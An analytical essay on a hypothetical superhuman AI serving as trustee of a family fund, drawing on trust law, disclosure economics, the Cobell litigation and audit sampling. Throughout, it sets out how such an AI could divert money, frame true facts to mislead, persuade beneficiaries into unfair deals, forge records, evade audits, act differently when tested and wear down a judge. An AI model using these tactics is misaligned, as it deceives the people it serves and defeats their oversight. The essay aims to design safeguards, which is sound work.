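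### Lawful ways to keep a claimant quiet

Even a beneficiary who learns of the breach in time may have good reason not to sue. Some trust instruments contain a no-contest clause, under which a beneficiary who brings a challenge loses their share. Settlors use these clauses to prevent family feuds, but a broad one also protects the trustee.

Suppose each sibling's share is worth $50 million, and a successful suit over the whole $30 million would add $15 million to it. Under a clause that took away a losing claimant's entire share, suing would be worthwhile on average only if

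q × $15 million > (1 − q) × $50 million

where q is her chance of winning. That requires q to be above about 77%. In the harder case, the record had a 60% chance of proving the breach and the court then had a 70% chance of deciding correctly, so q would be 42%. A sibling who was certain that the AI had broken the trust would still be wise to keep quiet.

Florida does not enforce no-contest clauses at all, and many other states will not enforce one against a person who had probable cause to sue. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, courts should not enforce a clause that would interfere with the proper administration of the trust. The probable-cause rule gives a beneficiary only limited protection, because she has to judge the strength of her evidence before she sues, and the trustee holds most of it.

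A trustee can also ask beneficiaries to consent to a transaction in advance, or to release it from liability afterwards. Human trustees routinely seek releases when they make a final payment. Under the Code, a release does not bind a beneficiary who was unaware of her rights or of the material facts, or whom the trustee induced to sign by improper conduct. These exceptions may not help a 25-year-old who has every relevant fact and signs because the AI explained very well why the premium was worth paying.

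Courts have held trustees liable for payments that beneficiaries agreed to. In the English case *Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts* (1964), a bank serving as trustee paid trust money to a family's adult children, and the parents used much of it for themselves. Although the children had agreed to the payments, the Court of Appeal held the bank liable for some of them because the bank should have seen that the children were acting under their parents' influence. The judges could see who had benefited and knew that parents often have influence over their children. An AI's influence over a beneficiary might be at least as strong, but it would leave less evidence if it consisted of years of helpful and mostly accurate advice.

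The least confrontational way for a trustee to avoid a lawsuit is to use its discretion over payments to favour whoever seems most likely to complain. It might pay for the older sibling's house or approve a generous fee for the family's lawyer, and each decision could be defensible. The money would come from the siblings' own trust. The trust might also pay for the trustee's defence if someone did sue, because a trustee can generally charge the trust for the cost of defending itself if it acted properly. Favouring someone to prevent a lawsuit is an improper use of discretion, but a claimant would have to prove the motive, and in England the trustee need not give its reasons.

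### Better claimants and longer deadlines

A settlor could appoint an independent enforcer to watch the trustee and sue if necessary. *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (Gillen, 2016) recommends letting settlors name possible enforcers for every type of express trust, including trusts for people and for charity. Purpose trusts show that courts can work with a claimant who has no personal stake in the property, but not that appointed enforcers are good at finding breaches. An enforcer loses nothing by failing to act, so the job needs a salary, a budget for experts and liability for neglect. For the siblings' fund, spending $500,000 a year on enforcement would use 0.5% of the assets and equal a tenth of what the AI is diverting. The trustee should have no say over that money.

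Appointing an enforcer should also not take away anyone else's right to sue. The Cayman Islands have a type of trust that only an appointed enforcer can enforce, even if it has beneficiaries. With a superhuman trustee, this arrangement would be a mistake, because the trustee would have only one person to mislead or win over.

Letting more people sue is cheaper. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that donors often cannot go to court to enforce the purpose of a gift. The group campaigns for donors' rights and has promoted a model bill on the subject in several states. The usual objection is that charities would face harassing lawsuits. California's Supreme Court took that risk seriously in 1964 when it let people other than the attorney general enforce charitable trusts, but it worried mainly about suits from the general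 public.

With an AI trustee, the most useful extra claimant might be a rival AI company, which could have the expertise to spot a breach and a commercial reason to look for one. It would also have a reason to bring bad cases. A court could require outsiders to show some evidence before a suit goes ahead, but if it requires too much, they won't be able to sue either, because the trustee controls the evidence. Wider standing also doesn't help people who don't know that something is wrong.

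Starting the clock only when a beneficiary understands the claim would address the page-212 problem more directly, but it is hard to prove what another person understood. A claimant could deny years later that she had understood, so an honest trustee would never be safe from complaints about old decisions whose records and witnesses were gone. If the trustee had kept a record of every conversation with her, it might also have the best evidence of what she understood.

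Tying the deadline to things a court can check would be more practical. The law could require the trustee to put the strongest claim anyone might bring against it on the first page of each report, in plain words, with the amount at stake. An honest trustee could do this easily. If a dishonest one left out a claim it knew about, the one-year deadline for that claim would not start to run. A court would still have to work out what the AI knew, but the family would no longer lose a claim because of a sentence on page 212. A child's deadline could also be put off until adulthood, whatever reports a parent had received. Public enforcers can be given more time too. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, while Musk had three.

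The siblings could also have their own AI, which could read all 300 pages on the day they arrived, get quotes from other computing suppliers and draft a complaint. It would need to stay independent of the trustee and be capable enough not to be misled by the explanations that misled the mother. It could not sue in its own name without a change in the law, so an adult would still have to decide to act on its advice.

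Such an adviser could also make the family's legal position worse. If the mother had an AI that could have spotted the overpayment, a judge might decide that she should have known about it as soon as the report arrived, even if the AI missed it. Legislators who wanted families to use these advisers would need to provide that the time limit for suing does not start to run when a report arrives if the AI misses the overpayment in it.

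## Getting information that beneficiaries can use

A beneficiary who is entitled to sue and within the time limit still has to find out what the trustee did and whether it was wrong. Trust law gives her rights to information, but judges and legislators designed those rights with human trustees in mind. A human trustee can hide a fact, but is rarely much better than other people at choosing which true facts to disclose.

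### What a trustee must tell, and to whom

Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code sets the American default for what trustees must disclose. A trustee must send annual reports, answer questions, and give any beneficiary who asks a complete copy of the trust instrument. Within 60 days of taking office, it must identify itself to the "qualified" beneficiaries, roughly those who can receive payments now or are next in line. It must also notify them before changing its own pay. Beneficiaries with more remote interests get reports only if they request them. Under Vermont Statutes' *Duty to inform and report*, the trustee of a charitable trust likewise need not send the attorney general these notices unless asked.

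The Code's official comments, reprinted by the Kansas Judicial Council with its own notes, say that the annual report is usually enough. A trustee must volunteer more information if it deals with a beneficiary on its own account, and may have to give advance notice before it sells land, a family business or another asset that is hard to value. An ordinary-looking computing contract would not obviously trigger either duty unless someone already knew that the AI had a stake in the supplier's growth. The comments don't settle whether a trustee can withhold its lawyer's advice, because American courts disagree, and an AI that did its own legal analysis might have no such advice to withhold.

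English law leaves more to the judge. Vadim Schmidt was 19 when his father, a senior executive at the Russian oil company Lukoil, died without a will in 1997. His father had helped set up two Isle of Man trusts that received more than $105 million. Schmidt won a court order for information, but someone had made parts of the documents unreadable, and he said the disclosure "raised more questions than it answered." The island's appeal court then refused him fuller accounts because he owned no fixed share of either trust. He appealed to the Privy Council, the island's final court of appeal, which held in *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003) that disclosure is part of a court's power to supervise trusts, so even someone who might never receive a payment can ask for it.

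Under the same ruling, no beneficiary has an automatic right to trust documents. A judge weighs the request against other people's confidentiality and can limit who sees the papers. According to Casemine's case summary, *Schmidt v. Rosewood Trust Ltd (Isle of Man)*, the Privy Council restored an order for confidential disclosure to independent accountants. A court could use the same method to let an expert, or another AI, inspect a superhuman trustee's files.

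In 1964, the Court of Appeal applied the English rule that trustees need not give their reasons in *Re Londonderry's Settlement*. A beneficiary had objected when the trustees gave the remaining capital to other people. She already had the accounts, but she also asked for the minutes, agendas and letters behind the decision. The judges refused because they feared that explanations would embitter families and that few people would agree to be trustees if they had to defend every choice to disappointed relatives.

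Mr Justice Briggs reviewed the rule in the High Court case *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008). He traced it to a judgment of 1851, which makes it safest for trustees to give no reasons for their decisions. A court can correct a decision if the trustees give a bad reason for it, but has nothing to correct if they say only that they met and considered the matter. The protection is weaker once a genuine lawsuit is under way, because relevance then matters much more than confidentiality, though English courts resist people who sue merely to fish for documents.

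The argument about recruiting trustees hardly applies to an AI, which may not find family quarrels unpleasant. A frank account of why one sibling received more than the other could still do lasting damage, so the argument about families does apply. But Briggs described the principle as protecting decisions about who gets what, so using it to protect a computing contract would be a stretch.

### Beneficiaries who do not know there is a trust

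Settlors who create a silent trust, one whose terms keep it secret from the beneficiaries, usually worry that heirs who expect money will not work. The Code as drafted does not let a settlor remove the duty to tell beneficiaries aged 25 or over that an irrevocable trust exists. Thomas (2018) explains in *Drafting Intentionally Defective Grantor Trusts as Silent Trusts* that many states have altered the Code's disclosure rules.

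Mondaq's *How Much to Say and When* lists seven states that allow silent trusts, whose trustees don't have to keep beneficiaries informed: Alaska, Delaware, Nevada, New Hampshire, South Dakota, Tennessee and Wyoming. Michigan joined them in 2023, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Silent Trusts* (2023). Utah Code's *Duty to inform and report* (2025) now makes the duty to keep beneficiaries informed subject to the terms of the trust. The silence can last until a beneficiary reaches a certain age, the settlor dies, or some other event occurs.

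Zwicker and Lipson (2025) note that in the meantime the trustee often reports to a "designated representative", who is likely to be a trusted adviser of the older generation. The Delaware statute quoted in Morris Nichols' *Designated Representatives* allows the representative to bind the beneficiary in court proceedings unless the trust instrument provides otherwise. The trustee would have only one person to win over, as with a Cayman enforcer, and the beneficiaries might never have heard of that person.

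A trust can also become silent later. Erskine points out that trustees can change a trust's governing law, or move its assets into a new trust in a more permissive state, without the beneficiaries' knowledge. An AI that compared the laws of every state would find those options quickly.

### How true statements can mislead

Suppose the siblings' trust is not silent, and the AI pays its supplier $8 million a year for computing that rivals sell for $3 million. The AI could hide the overpayment from the siblings' mother without lying.

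The AI could withhold a fact. For example, it might report the price but leave out the three lower quotes it obtained. The mother would discover this if she knew to ask whether there were other quotes.

It could flood her with information, as in the report that mentioned cheaper suppliers on page 212. Asking for more information makes this worse.

The trustee could also frame the facts selectively. On page one of its report, it might truthfully state that the trust's computing costs fell by 8% this year, but leave out that market prices fell by 40%. A beneficiary could have every document and understand that sentence, yet not think to compare the trust's costs with market prices unless she already knew the market.

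A superhuman trustee's advantage is probably greatest in framing, such as choosing which comparisons to include in a report. If the trustee withholds information, a later investigator can point to the gap, and if it buries information in a 300-page report, software can search the report in seconds. Misleading framing is harder to identify because there is no complete list of fair comparisons to check a report against, and honest trustees also have to leave some out.

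### When silence gives a trustee away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an economic argument for why withholding information should fail. In their models, sellers know the quality of their goods and can stay silent about it, but they cannot lie because buyers can check whatever the sellers show them.

Suppose the AI trustee could have overpaid by any amount from zero to $8 million, with every amount equally likely. If it shows no competing quotes, the mother assumes the average, $4 million. A trustee that overpaid by less than that would look better if it produced the quotes, so it does. She now knows that a silent trustee overpaid by at least $4 million, so her estimate rises to $6 million. Trustees that overpaid by less than $6 million then produce their quotes as well. The process continues until only a trustee that overpaid by the full $8 million has nothing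 to gain by producing its quotes, so she can infer that amount from silence.

This reasoning holds only if the reader knows that the trustee has quotes, knows which way the trustee would like to mislead her, and assumes the worst when she sees none. Disclosure must also take little money or effort. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory experiment in which players with unfavourable information often withheld it, and the players who had to guess what it was guessed too favourably.

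With a superhuman trustee, the most likely failure is that the reader does not know what the trustee could have shown. The mother can notice a missing quote, but she would not think to ask for a forecast of how the supplier's growth will affect the AI's own aims if it had never occurred to her that such a forecast could exist. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) describes a milder version of this problem that already exists, in which people do not know what information companies hold about them because AI can infer facts they never disclosed.

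The law also weakens the argument. If every English trustee may refuse to give reasons, and lawyers advise all of them to refuse, honest and dishonest trustees will both stay silent, and the beneficiary can conclude nothing from the silence. In a silent trust, the representative may be the only person who reads what the trustee discloses.

### Asking for consent

Trustees also disclose facts when they want a beneficiary to approve something. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow calculated how much someone in that position can gain by choosing what the other person learns. Their example was a prosecutor and a judge, but the same calculation applies to a trustee and a beneficiary.

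Suppose the older sibling is now an adult, and the AI asks her to approve 100 deals. Its goal is to get all of them approved. She knows that 30% of such deals are fair to her, and she approves a deal if she is at least 50% confident that it is fair. She would refuse every deal if the AI told her nothing, and approve 30 if it honestly reported which deals were fair.

The AI does better if it reports "fair" for all 30 fair deals and for 30 of the 70 unfair ones. She then hears "fair" 60 times. Half of those deals are fair and half are unfair, so her confidence in each is exactly 50% and she approves all 60, which doubles the AI's approvals. She has made no error of reasoning, because she knows how the AI reports and has worked out the odds correctly.

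Suppose a fair deal gains her $1 million and an unfair one costs her $1 million, which fits her 50% threshold. Honest reports would have been worth $30 million to her. Under the AI's rule, the gains and losses cancel out, so she ends up where she would have been if she had refused every deal.

The AI could get this result without lying, by choosing a valuation method that passes every fair deal and 3 in 7 unfair ones, and then reporting which deals passed.

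The model assumes that the AI trustee chooses its reporting rule in advance, that the beneficiary knows the rule, and that the AI cannot depart from it after seeing a particular deal. Without that commitment, the AI would be tempted to call every deal fair. The beneficiary would expect this, so she would ignore the reports and refuse every deal. Human trustees have few ways to bind themselves like this. An AI might have more, since an outsider could run a copy of it on thousands of invented deals and measure how often it reports "fair". The beneficiary could learn the rule from that test only if the AI behaved the same way when it suspected it was being tested.

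A beneficiary who wrongly believed that the reports were honest would do much worse. The AI could call every deal fair, and she would approve all 100, including 70 unfair ones. A stricter beneficiary who insisted on 75% confidence that a deal was fair would do better. The AI could slip in only 10 unfair deals, and she would come out $20 million ahead. But she would have to keep to that standard and refuse a deal that was 60% likely to be fair, even when accepting it looked sensible.

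### What experiments with current AI show

One response is to abolish the *Londonderry* rule for AIs and require the trustee to explain its decisions. That would help only if the explanations matched the real reasons. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that an AI agent typically composes its explanation after the fact, while its actual reasoning stays hidden.

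Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning also tended to be longer when it didn't mention using the hint.

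Newer models may do better or worse, and the experiment doesn't show that the models tested meant to deceive anyone. But even without intent to deceive, an AI ordered by a court to state why it chose its supplier could give a detailed, plausible answer that omitted the deciding factor, so the court could not treat detail as a sign of candour.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive of the strategies they compared was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. It also made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect on average.

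The result about facts suggests that a trustee that gives a beneficiary many facts may also be persuading her. This is a problem for disclosure law, which treats more information as a protection. The result about tailoring is mildly reassuring, but those models knew only a few details about strangers and talked to them for minutes, whereas an AI trustee could have known the siblings since childhood.

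People also lose no money by changing a political opinion. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion with money at stake in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People answered quiz questions for pay while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. They went along with the AI about 68% of the time and with the human about 60%, and the AI was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers. So a model that companies have long since surpassed was already better than a motivated amateur at talking people into answers that lost them money. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a beneficiary who has time to think and an adviser of her own.

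An adviser helps only if it is good enough, and the person it advises may not be able to tell whether it is. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. In two of the four versions of the market, a coin flip decided whether a person's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

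Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

The closest match to the siblings is a buyer with a weak agent facing a seller with a strong one. Buyers represented by Haiku paid sellers represented by Opus $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when Opus represented both sides, although the mix of goods may explain part of the gap. The market was small and friendly, and no agent was trying to conceal a breach of trust. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a family's satisfaction with its AI trustee or AI adviser as evidence that either is serving the family well.

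### Repairs

The Code deliberately prescribes no format. It uses the word "report" rather than "accounting" so that nobody will think formality is necessary, and a set of clear tax returns and brokerage statements might be enough. That is sensible for an uncle who looks after a nephew's savings, but legislators should prescribe the format for a superhuman trustee. Kansas has taken a small step by adding the rate of return to the required contents. A better form would have a single page for each large contract, with boxes for the price, the lowest comparable quote and any benefit to the trustee from the supplier's success.

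The mother can see from an empty box that something is missing, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument begins to apply again. The boxes also limit some of the trustee's choices about how to frame the information. But people have to design the form in advance, and a clever trustee will look for a breach that fits none of the boxes. For example, it might split the computing contract into 40 small ones, each too small to require a page.

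Questions chosen by the beneficiary are harder for the trustee to prepare for. According to the comments to the Code, a beneficiary should be able to judge for herself what information is relevant, which is why she gets the whole trust instrument and not extracts. The trustee can refuse a request that is unreasonable in the circumstances, though an AI that answers in seconds at almost no cost would have little excuse for refusing. But the mother can ask only about what she can imagine, and the trustee writes the answer. Questions would probably work best if they came from several people who had not consulted the trustee first, and if they asked for things an outsider could check, such as the supplier's price to other customers.

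An independent explainer would read the trustee's files and tell the family what they mean. The accountants in *Schmidt* are a precedent, and the explainer could be another AI. The consent model shows how many unfair deals the explainer must catch to be useful. Suppose it catches half of them. Knowing this, the trustee AI reports "fair" for 60 of the 70 unfair deals instead of 30. The explainer catches 30 of those, and the sibling approves the other 30 along with the 30 fair deals, which is as many unfair deals as before. In this example, an explainer reduces that number only if it catches more than 4 in 7 unfair deals. If it caught 80%, at most 14 would get through.

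That result depends on two things a legislature could change: the AI loses nothing when the explainer catches it, and the sibling still agrees at 50% confidence. If the trustee lost part of its fee or risked its position for each false or misleading answer of "fair", even a mediocre explainer would deter some of these answers. The family or the court should choose the explainer, and should not choose a copy of the trustee's own model, which might accept the same misleading arguments.

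Legislators could also strengthen the Code's rule on uninformed consent so that consent lapses automatically whenever the trustee left out a material fact, and require the trustee to prove that it disclosed everything. On its own, this would encourage flooding, since the trustee would be safest disclosing everything in 10,000 pages. The rule would have to be combined with the fixed form, so that a fact counted as disclosed only if it appeared on the page for that contract. Someone would also have to discover the omission. Even then, the Code protects outsiders who deal with a trustee in good faith, so a supplier that didn't know about the breach could keep its money, and the family would have to recover the loss from the trustee.

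The comments to the Code contain a more promising rule for a beneficiary who knew every fact and signed because the AI persuaded her. When a beneficiary approves a transaction in which the trustee has a personal interest, her approval binds her only if the deal was fair and reasonable. A judge applying that rule can look at the price without considering what she understood or how the AI persuaded her. Extending the rule to every large contract would give honest trustees less certainty, because a beneficiary could approve a deal and challenge it later. The judge would also need reliable evidence of what the deal was worth.

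## Checking the accounts when the trustee keeps the records

A judge who needs to know what a trustee did usually starts with the trustee's own accounts. To compensate for this reliance, trust law puts much of the burden of proof on whoever should have kept the records. The rule works well when the trustee is a relative who has lost some receipts. It has also been tested once on a very large scale against a trustee more powerful than its beneficiaries, in a lawsuit over money that the United States government held for Native Americans.

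### Who has to prove what

The Uniform Trust Code requires a trustee to keep adequate records and, where feasible, to ensure that an outside party's records show the trust's ownership. The Code of the District of Columbia's *Recordkeeping and identification of trust property* lets a trustee invest the property of several trusts together if its records clearly show each trust's share. Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Recordkeeping and identification of trust property* applies the rule about outside records only to trustees that are not subject to banking regulation. Exempting regulated trustees makes sense if bank examiners are checking their books. But a company that ran an AI trustee under a banking licence would also be exempt, even if its examiners could not follow what the AI was doing.

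A beneficiary who doubts the trustee's records can ask a court to order an accounting. The trustee must then list what it started with, received, paid out and still holds. The list must contain enough detail for her to tell easily whether the trustee has carried out the trust faithfully, as the appeals court judge David Sentelle wrote in *Cobell v. Salazar* (2009).

If a beneficiary says the account leaves out money that the trustee received or should have received, she normally has to produce some evidence of it. If she challenges a payment, the trustee has to prove that it made the payment and that the trust allowed it. So if the AI in the invented trust lists $8 million for computing, the siblings can make the AI justify the entry.

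When a trustee has no records to justify its spending, courts resolve the doubt against it, because otherwise a trustee could profit by losing its receipts. Suppose the siblings' fund received $10 million in rent and the AI can document only $7 million of spending. The AI owes the fund the other $3 million, even if some of that money went on the children's school fees.

The presumption has limits. Judge James Robertson's August 2008 opinion in the same litigation quotes a treatise under which "all presumptions are against" a trustee with poor records, but it also quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, which says only that a court may resolve doubts against the trustee. Beneficiaries can also lose the right to complain if they know how a trustee keeps its accounts and don't object for years.

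### A trustee that had lost its records

In 1887 Congress began breaking up Native American reservations into plots of up to 160 acres for individual owners, with the government holding the land in trust. The trusts were to last 25 years, but Congress extended them indefinitely in 1934. The government collects rent and royalties from farming, timber and oil, and pays them into individual accounts. The owners cannot sell or lease the land without the government's consent. As owners died, their heirs divided the plots into ever smaller shares. The Interior Department estimated that 58,000 tracts had more than 1.4 million fractional interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012), a history of the case written for Congress.

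In 1994 Congress ordered the department to account for the money. Two years later the department had not started, and Elouise Cobell and four others sued on behalf of more than 300,000 account holders. At first they asked only for an accounting and their legal costs.

The government conceded that it did not know how many accounts it managed or how much each should contain. In *Cobell v. Kempthorne*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Robertson later found that nobody had ever done a real accounting of the trust. Until 1991 the department deleted computer data more than six years old to reduce the load on its computers, and it had erased everything from before 1985. Until 2005 it had no system for tracking what leaseholders owed, and relied on them to pay the right amount on time. Paul Homan, a former special trustee for the funds, called the record system the worst he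 had ever seen, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Some of the destruction happened during the lawsuit. In 1996 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to produce documents. In February 1999 he held Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and an assistant secretary in contempt for disobeying two such orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Judge Finds Rubin, Babbitt in Contempt*. Their penalty was to pay the legal fees and other expenses the delay had caused, according to CBS News' *Officials Cited In Indian Case*.

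Shortly before that ruling, Treasury lawyers learned that staff were shredding old payment records. The lawyers stopped the shredding after 162 boxes had been destroyed, but did not tell Lamberth for three months. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials Destroyed Records on Native Americans, Judge Says* reports that a court-appointed investigator described "a system clearly out of control" and thought the lawyers had at first failed to see that the boxes mattered.

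Babbitt admitted at trial that the government had deliberately kept quiet about the unreliable balances to reduce the risk of lawsuits, according to the Native American Rights Fund, which helped bring the case.

In December 1999 Lamberth ruled that the government was in breach of trust, and the appeals court agreed in 2001. The beneficiaries had proved the breach in under five years, but they then spent most of a decade trying to get the accounting.

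### Why the court could not get an accounting

Lamberth first tried contempt again. After a 29-day trial in 2002, he held the new interior secretary, Gale Norton, and her assistant secretary in contempt, mostly for misleading him about the accounting and the department's computers. The appeals court reversed this in *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), in an opinion by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg. Ginsburg treated the contempt as criminal because Lamberth was punishing past conduct, and an official cannot be held in criminal contempt for what her predecessor did. He agreed that some of the reports filed in Norton's own time had painted an "overly sunny picture" of a new computer system, but the findings did not show fraud.

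An AI trustee could raise a similar problem without any change of government. If its developer replaced the model every few months, the misleading report might truthfully be blamed on an earlier version. A statute could avoid this by making the company liable for every version or requiring its bond to cover them all.

Ginsburg's court also overturned the reappointment of a monitor whom Lamberth had sent into the department. The monitor could investigate anything he thought relevant to reform, and he attended internal meetings and reported to the judge. The appeals court held that such an open-ended inquiry violated the adversarial system, in which the parties gather the evidence, and the separation of powers between courts and government. A private AI trustee could not rely on the separation of powers to keep out a similar monitor, but it might be able to rely on the adversarial system.

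In September 2003, after another long trial, Lamberth issued a detailed injunction that required the department to account for all funds since 1887 and barred it from checking only a sample of the land-based transactions. Congress responded within weeks by attaching a rider to a spending law, so that no statute or common-law principle could require the department to carry out the historical accounting until the end of 2004, unless Congress defined the duty more precisely before then. According to the House report, compliance could cost more than $6 billion.

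The appeals court threw out most of the injunction in December 2004. Lamberth reissued the accounting part two months later, after the rider had expired, and the appeals court threw that out too, holding that Congress had not meant to order the best imaginable accounting at any price. The injunction had raised the estimated cost from $335 million to more than $10 billion, and the work might have taken 200 years. Checking a transaction under $500 would on average have cost more than the transaction was worth. The department wanted to check about 75,000 of the roughly 25 million transactions under $500, or 0.3%, and the court approved of sampling.

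In July 2005 Lamberth ordered the department to warn account holders, in every letter it sent them, that its information about their trust property might be unreliable. His opinion accused it of "dirty tricks" and "outright villainy". A year later the appeals court cancelled the order and took him off the case. In *Cobell v. Kempthorne*, Judge David Tatel (2006) counted eight rulings against the department that his court had overturned, without dissent from any of the ten appeals judges who took part. He thought Lamberth's language and the reversals together would make a reasonable observer doubt that the department could get a fair hearing from him. But Tatel also wrote that the government "remains in breach of its trust responsibilities".

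So a trustee in breach had its judge removed, and the appeals court had good reasons for it. A superhuman trustee that could predict people might be able to get a judge like Lamberth removed without deceiving him, by frustrating him with lawful delays until he overreached and then appealing.

### Putting a price on missing records

Robertson took over in December 2006. In January 2008 he ruled that an adequate accounting was impossible, because Congress would never pay for one. The ruling did not settle how much the government owed when nobody could determine what was missing.

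The plaintiffs applied the presumption in full, treating the government's figures for money received as admissions but requiring proof of each payment out, such as a cashed cheque or an electronic transfer. From records for 1988 to 2002, they calculated that the government had paid out about 74% of what it received. They used that rate to fill most of the gaps back to 1887, and arrived at a shortfall of about $3.6 billion. They then added what the government would have saved by not borrowing that money, with compound interest, which brought the claim to about $47 billion.

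Robertson found serious mistakes in these figures. The plaintiffs had counted more than $800 million in mineral payments to members of the Osage tribe, most of which never passed through the accounts. They had also missed transfers that the government made between accounts without writing a cheque. Small errors grew over time, so that about $660,000 wrongly included for 1887 to 1889 became more than $44 million by 2007.

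The government's statistician, Frederick Scheuren, used a method called multiple imputation. A computer generated 10,000 plausible values for each missing figure from the surviving data, and the spread of the results gave a measure of the uncertainty in the total. His central estimate was a shortfall of $159.9 million in the accounts. The shortfall could be anywhere from zero to $365.7 million at 95% confidence, and as much as $455.6 million at 99% confidence.

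Robertson awarded $455.6 million. He accepted the trustee's model but resolved all the uncertainty within it in the beneficiaries' favor, by choosing the top of the widest range. This presumption was much weaker than the one the plaintiffs wanted, and he gave three reasons.

The first was cost. The appeals court had already refused to require proof of every transaction, so he thought it would be bizarre to make taxpayers pay for every transaction the government could not prove. He also thought the full presumption was unfair to a trustee with so many small transactions and records going back 121 years, especially as the claim would have come too late without the 1994 law. Lastly, the full presumption would produce a figure that was plainly wrong. No audit had found any sign that close to 30% of the trust's receipts had disappeared, and he thought the presumption was meant to settle doubts,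 not to give beneficiaries a windfall.

The first two reasons should matter little for an AI trustee. It could record every transaction from its first day at almost no cost, so neither expense nor volume would excuse a gap. The third reason is harder to dismiss, because a judge will still hesitate to order a payment that looks far too large, and a superhuman trustee could probably make almost any large figure look implausible.

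Robertson's method also depends on who builds the model. Scheuren was the only statistician to testify, and Robertson found him candid and fair. But suppose the siblings' AI has lost the records for $40 million of spending, of which it diverted $30 million. It owes $40 million under the full presumption, but under Robertson's version it owes the most that could plausibly be missing, as estimated by a statistical model. If the AI's own model puts that at $10 million and nobody on the other side can find the flaw, the AI keeps $20 million. To use this method safely, a court would need a model from someone the trustee did not choose.

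Robertson refused to award anything for the government's savings on borrowing, because the plaintiffs had not proved that the missing money had reduced its borrowing and because the government was immune from that kind of claim in his court. An AI would not have that immunity, but a claimant who wants the trustee's profits still has to prove roughly how large they were. That would be difficult if the profit was the growth of a supplier that served the AI's aims.

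Both sides appealed, and in July 2009 the appeals court vacated the award. Sentelle agreed that it would be "nuts" to spend billions to recover millions, but concluded that Robertson should have ordered a cheaper accounting instead of giving up on one. Without any accounting, nobody could tell which account holders were owed the money. The department now had to provide the best accounting it could with whatever Congress chose to spend. This was realistic, but it let Congress, which funded the trustee, decide how closely the trustee would be checked.

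The parties settled in December 2009, and Congress approved the deal a year later. The government agreed to pay $1.412 billion to account holders and landowners, and to provide $2 billion for buying fractional shares of land. The Native American Rights Fund gives the amounts as $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion. The difference is probably due to a late agreement, mentioned by the Congressional Research Service, to move $100 million from the second fund to the first. Account holders who had been waiting for an accounting each received $1,000 instead. The first fund was about three times the size of Robertson's award, but the settlement also ended claims he had not considered, such as mismanagement of the land. When the settlement became final in November 2012, more than 16 years after Cobell sued, nobody had established what most of the accounts should have held.

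The government's duty may have narrowed since. In *Cherokee Nation v. Department of the Interior* (2024), which concerned money held for a tribe, a federal judge found the government's past accountings inadequate. But the judge also held that the government owes only the accounting that the statutes' wording requires, even where ordinary trust law would require more.

*Cobell* is good evidence about a trustee with more power than its beneficiaries, but much weaker evidence about one with more intelligence. The government's main advantages were legal immunities and a legislature that could suspend its duties. The presumption mattered only because the government's records were terrible. A superhuman trustee would probably have the opposite strengths. It could not pass a law, but it could produce complete books for any year a court asked about, and the presumption would not help if those books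 were false.

### What an audit can catch

An auditor tests whether entries in the books are true by comparing them with vouchers, which are the invoices, receipts and contracts that support them. Most auditors check only a sample of the entries.

Suppose the AI's ledger has 10,000 entries, 20 of them false, and the auditor will recognise any false entry she examines. If she draws n entries at random, the chance that she finds at least one false entry is about

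1 − (1 − n/10,000)^20

A sample of 200 gives her about a 33% chance. To reach 95%, she needs to examine about 1,390 entries, or nearly one in seven. An AI auditor could easily check all 10,000, so sample size may soon stop being much of a problem.

The assumption that she will recognise a false entry matters more. If the trustee has forged a matching voucher for each false entry, she will find that the two agree. The table shows how her chance of catching at least one false entry depends on how often she can spot a forged voucher.

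| Chance of spotting a forged voucher | 200 entries checked | 1,390 checked | All 10,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 4% | 24% | 88% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 3% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the forgeries are perfect, auditors won't detect them however many records they check. Human forgers make mistakes, such as an invoice dated on a public holiday or a run of suspiciously round numbers, and auditors have learned to look for them. A superhuman trustee would know about these mistakes too and could avoid them.

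The trustee might also guess which entries the auditor will check. Auditors tend to look at the largest payments and at whatever went wrong last year, so the trustee could put false entries elsewhere. A truly random sample prevents this, as long as the auditor draws it after the trustee has handed over the finished ledger and all the vouchers.

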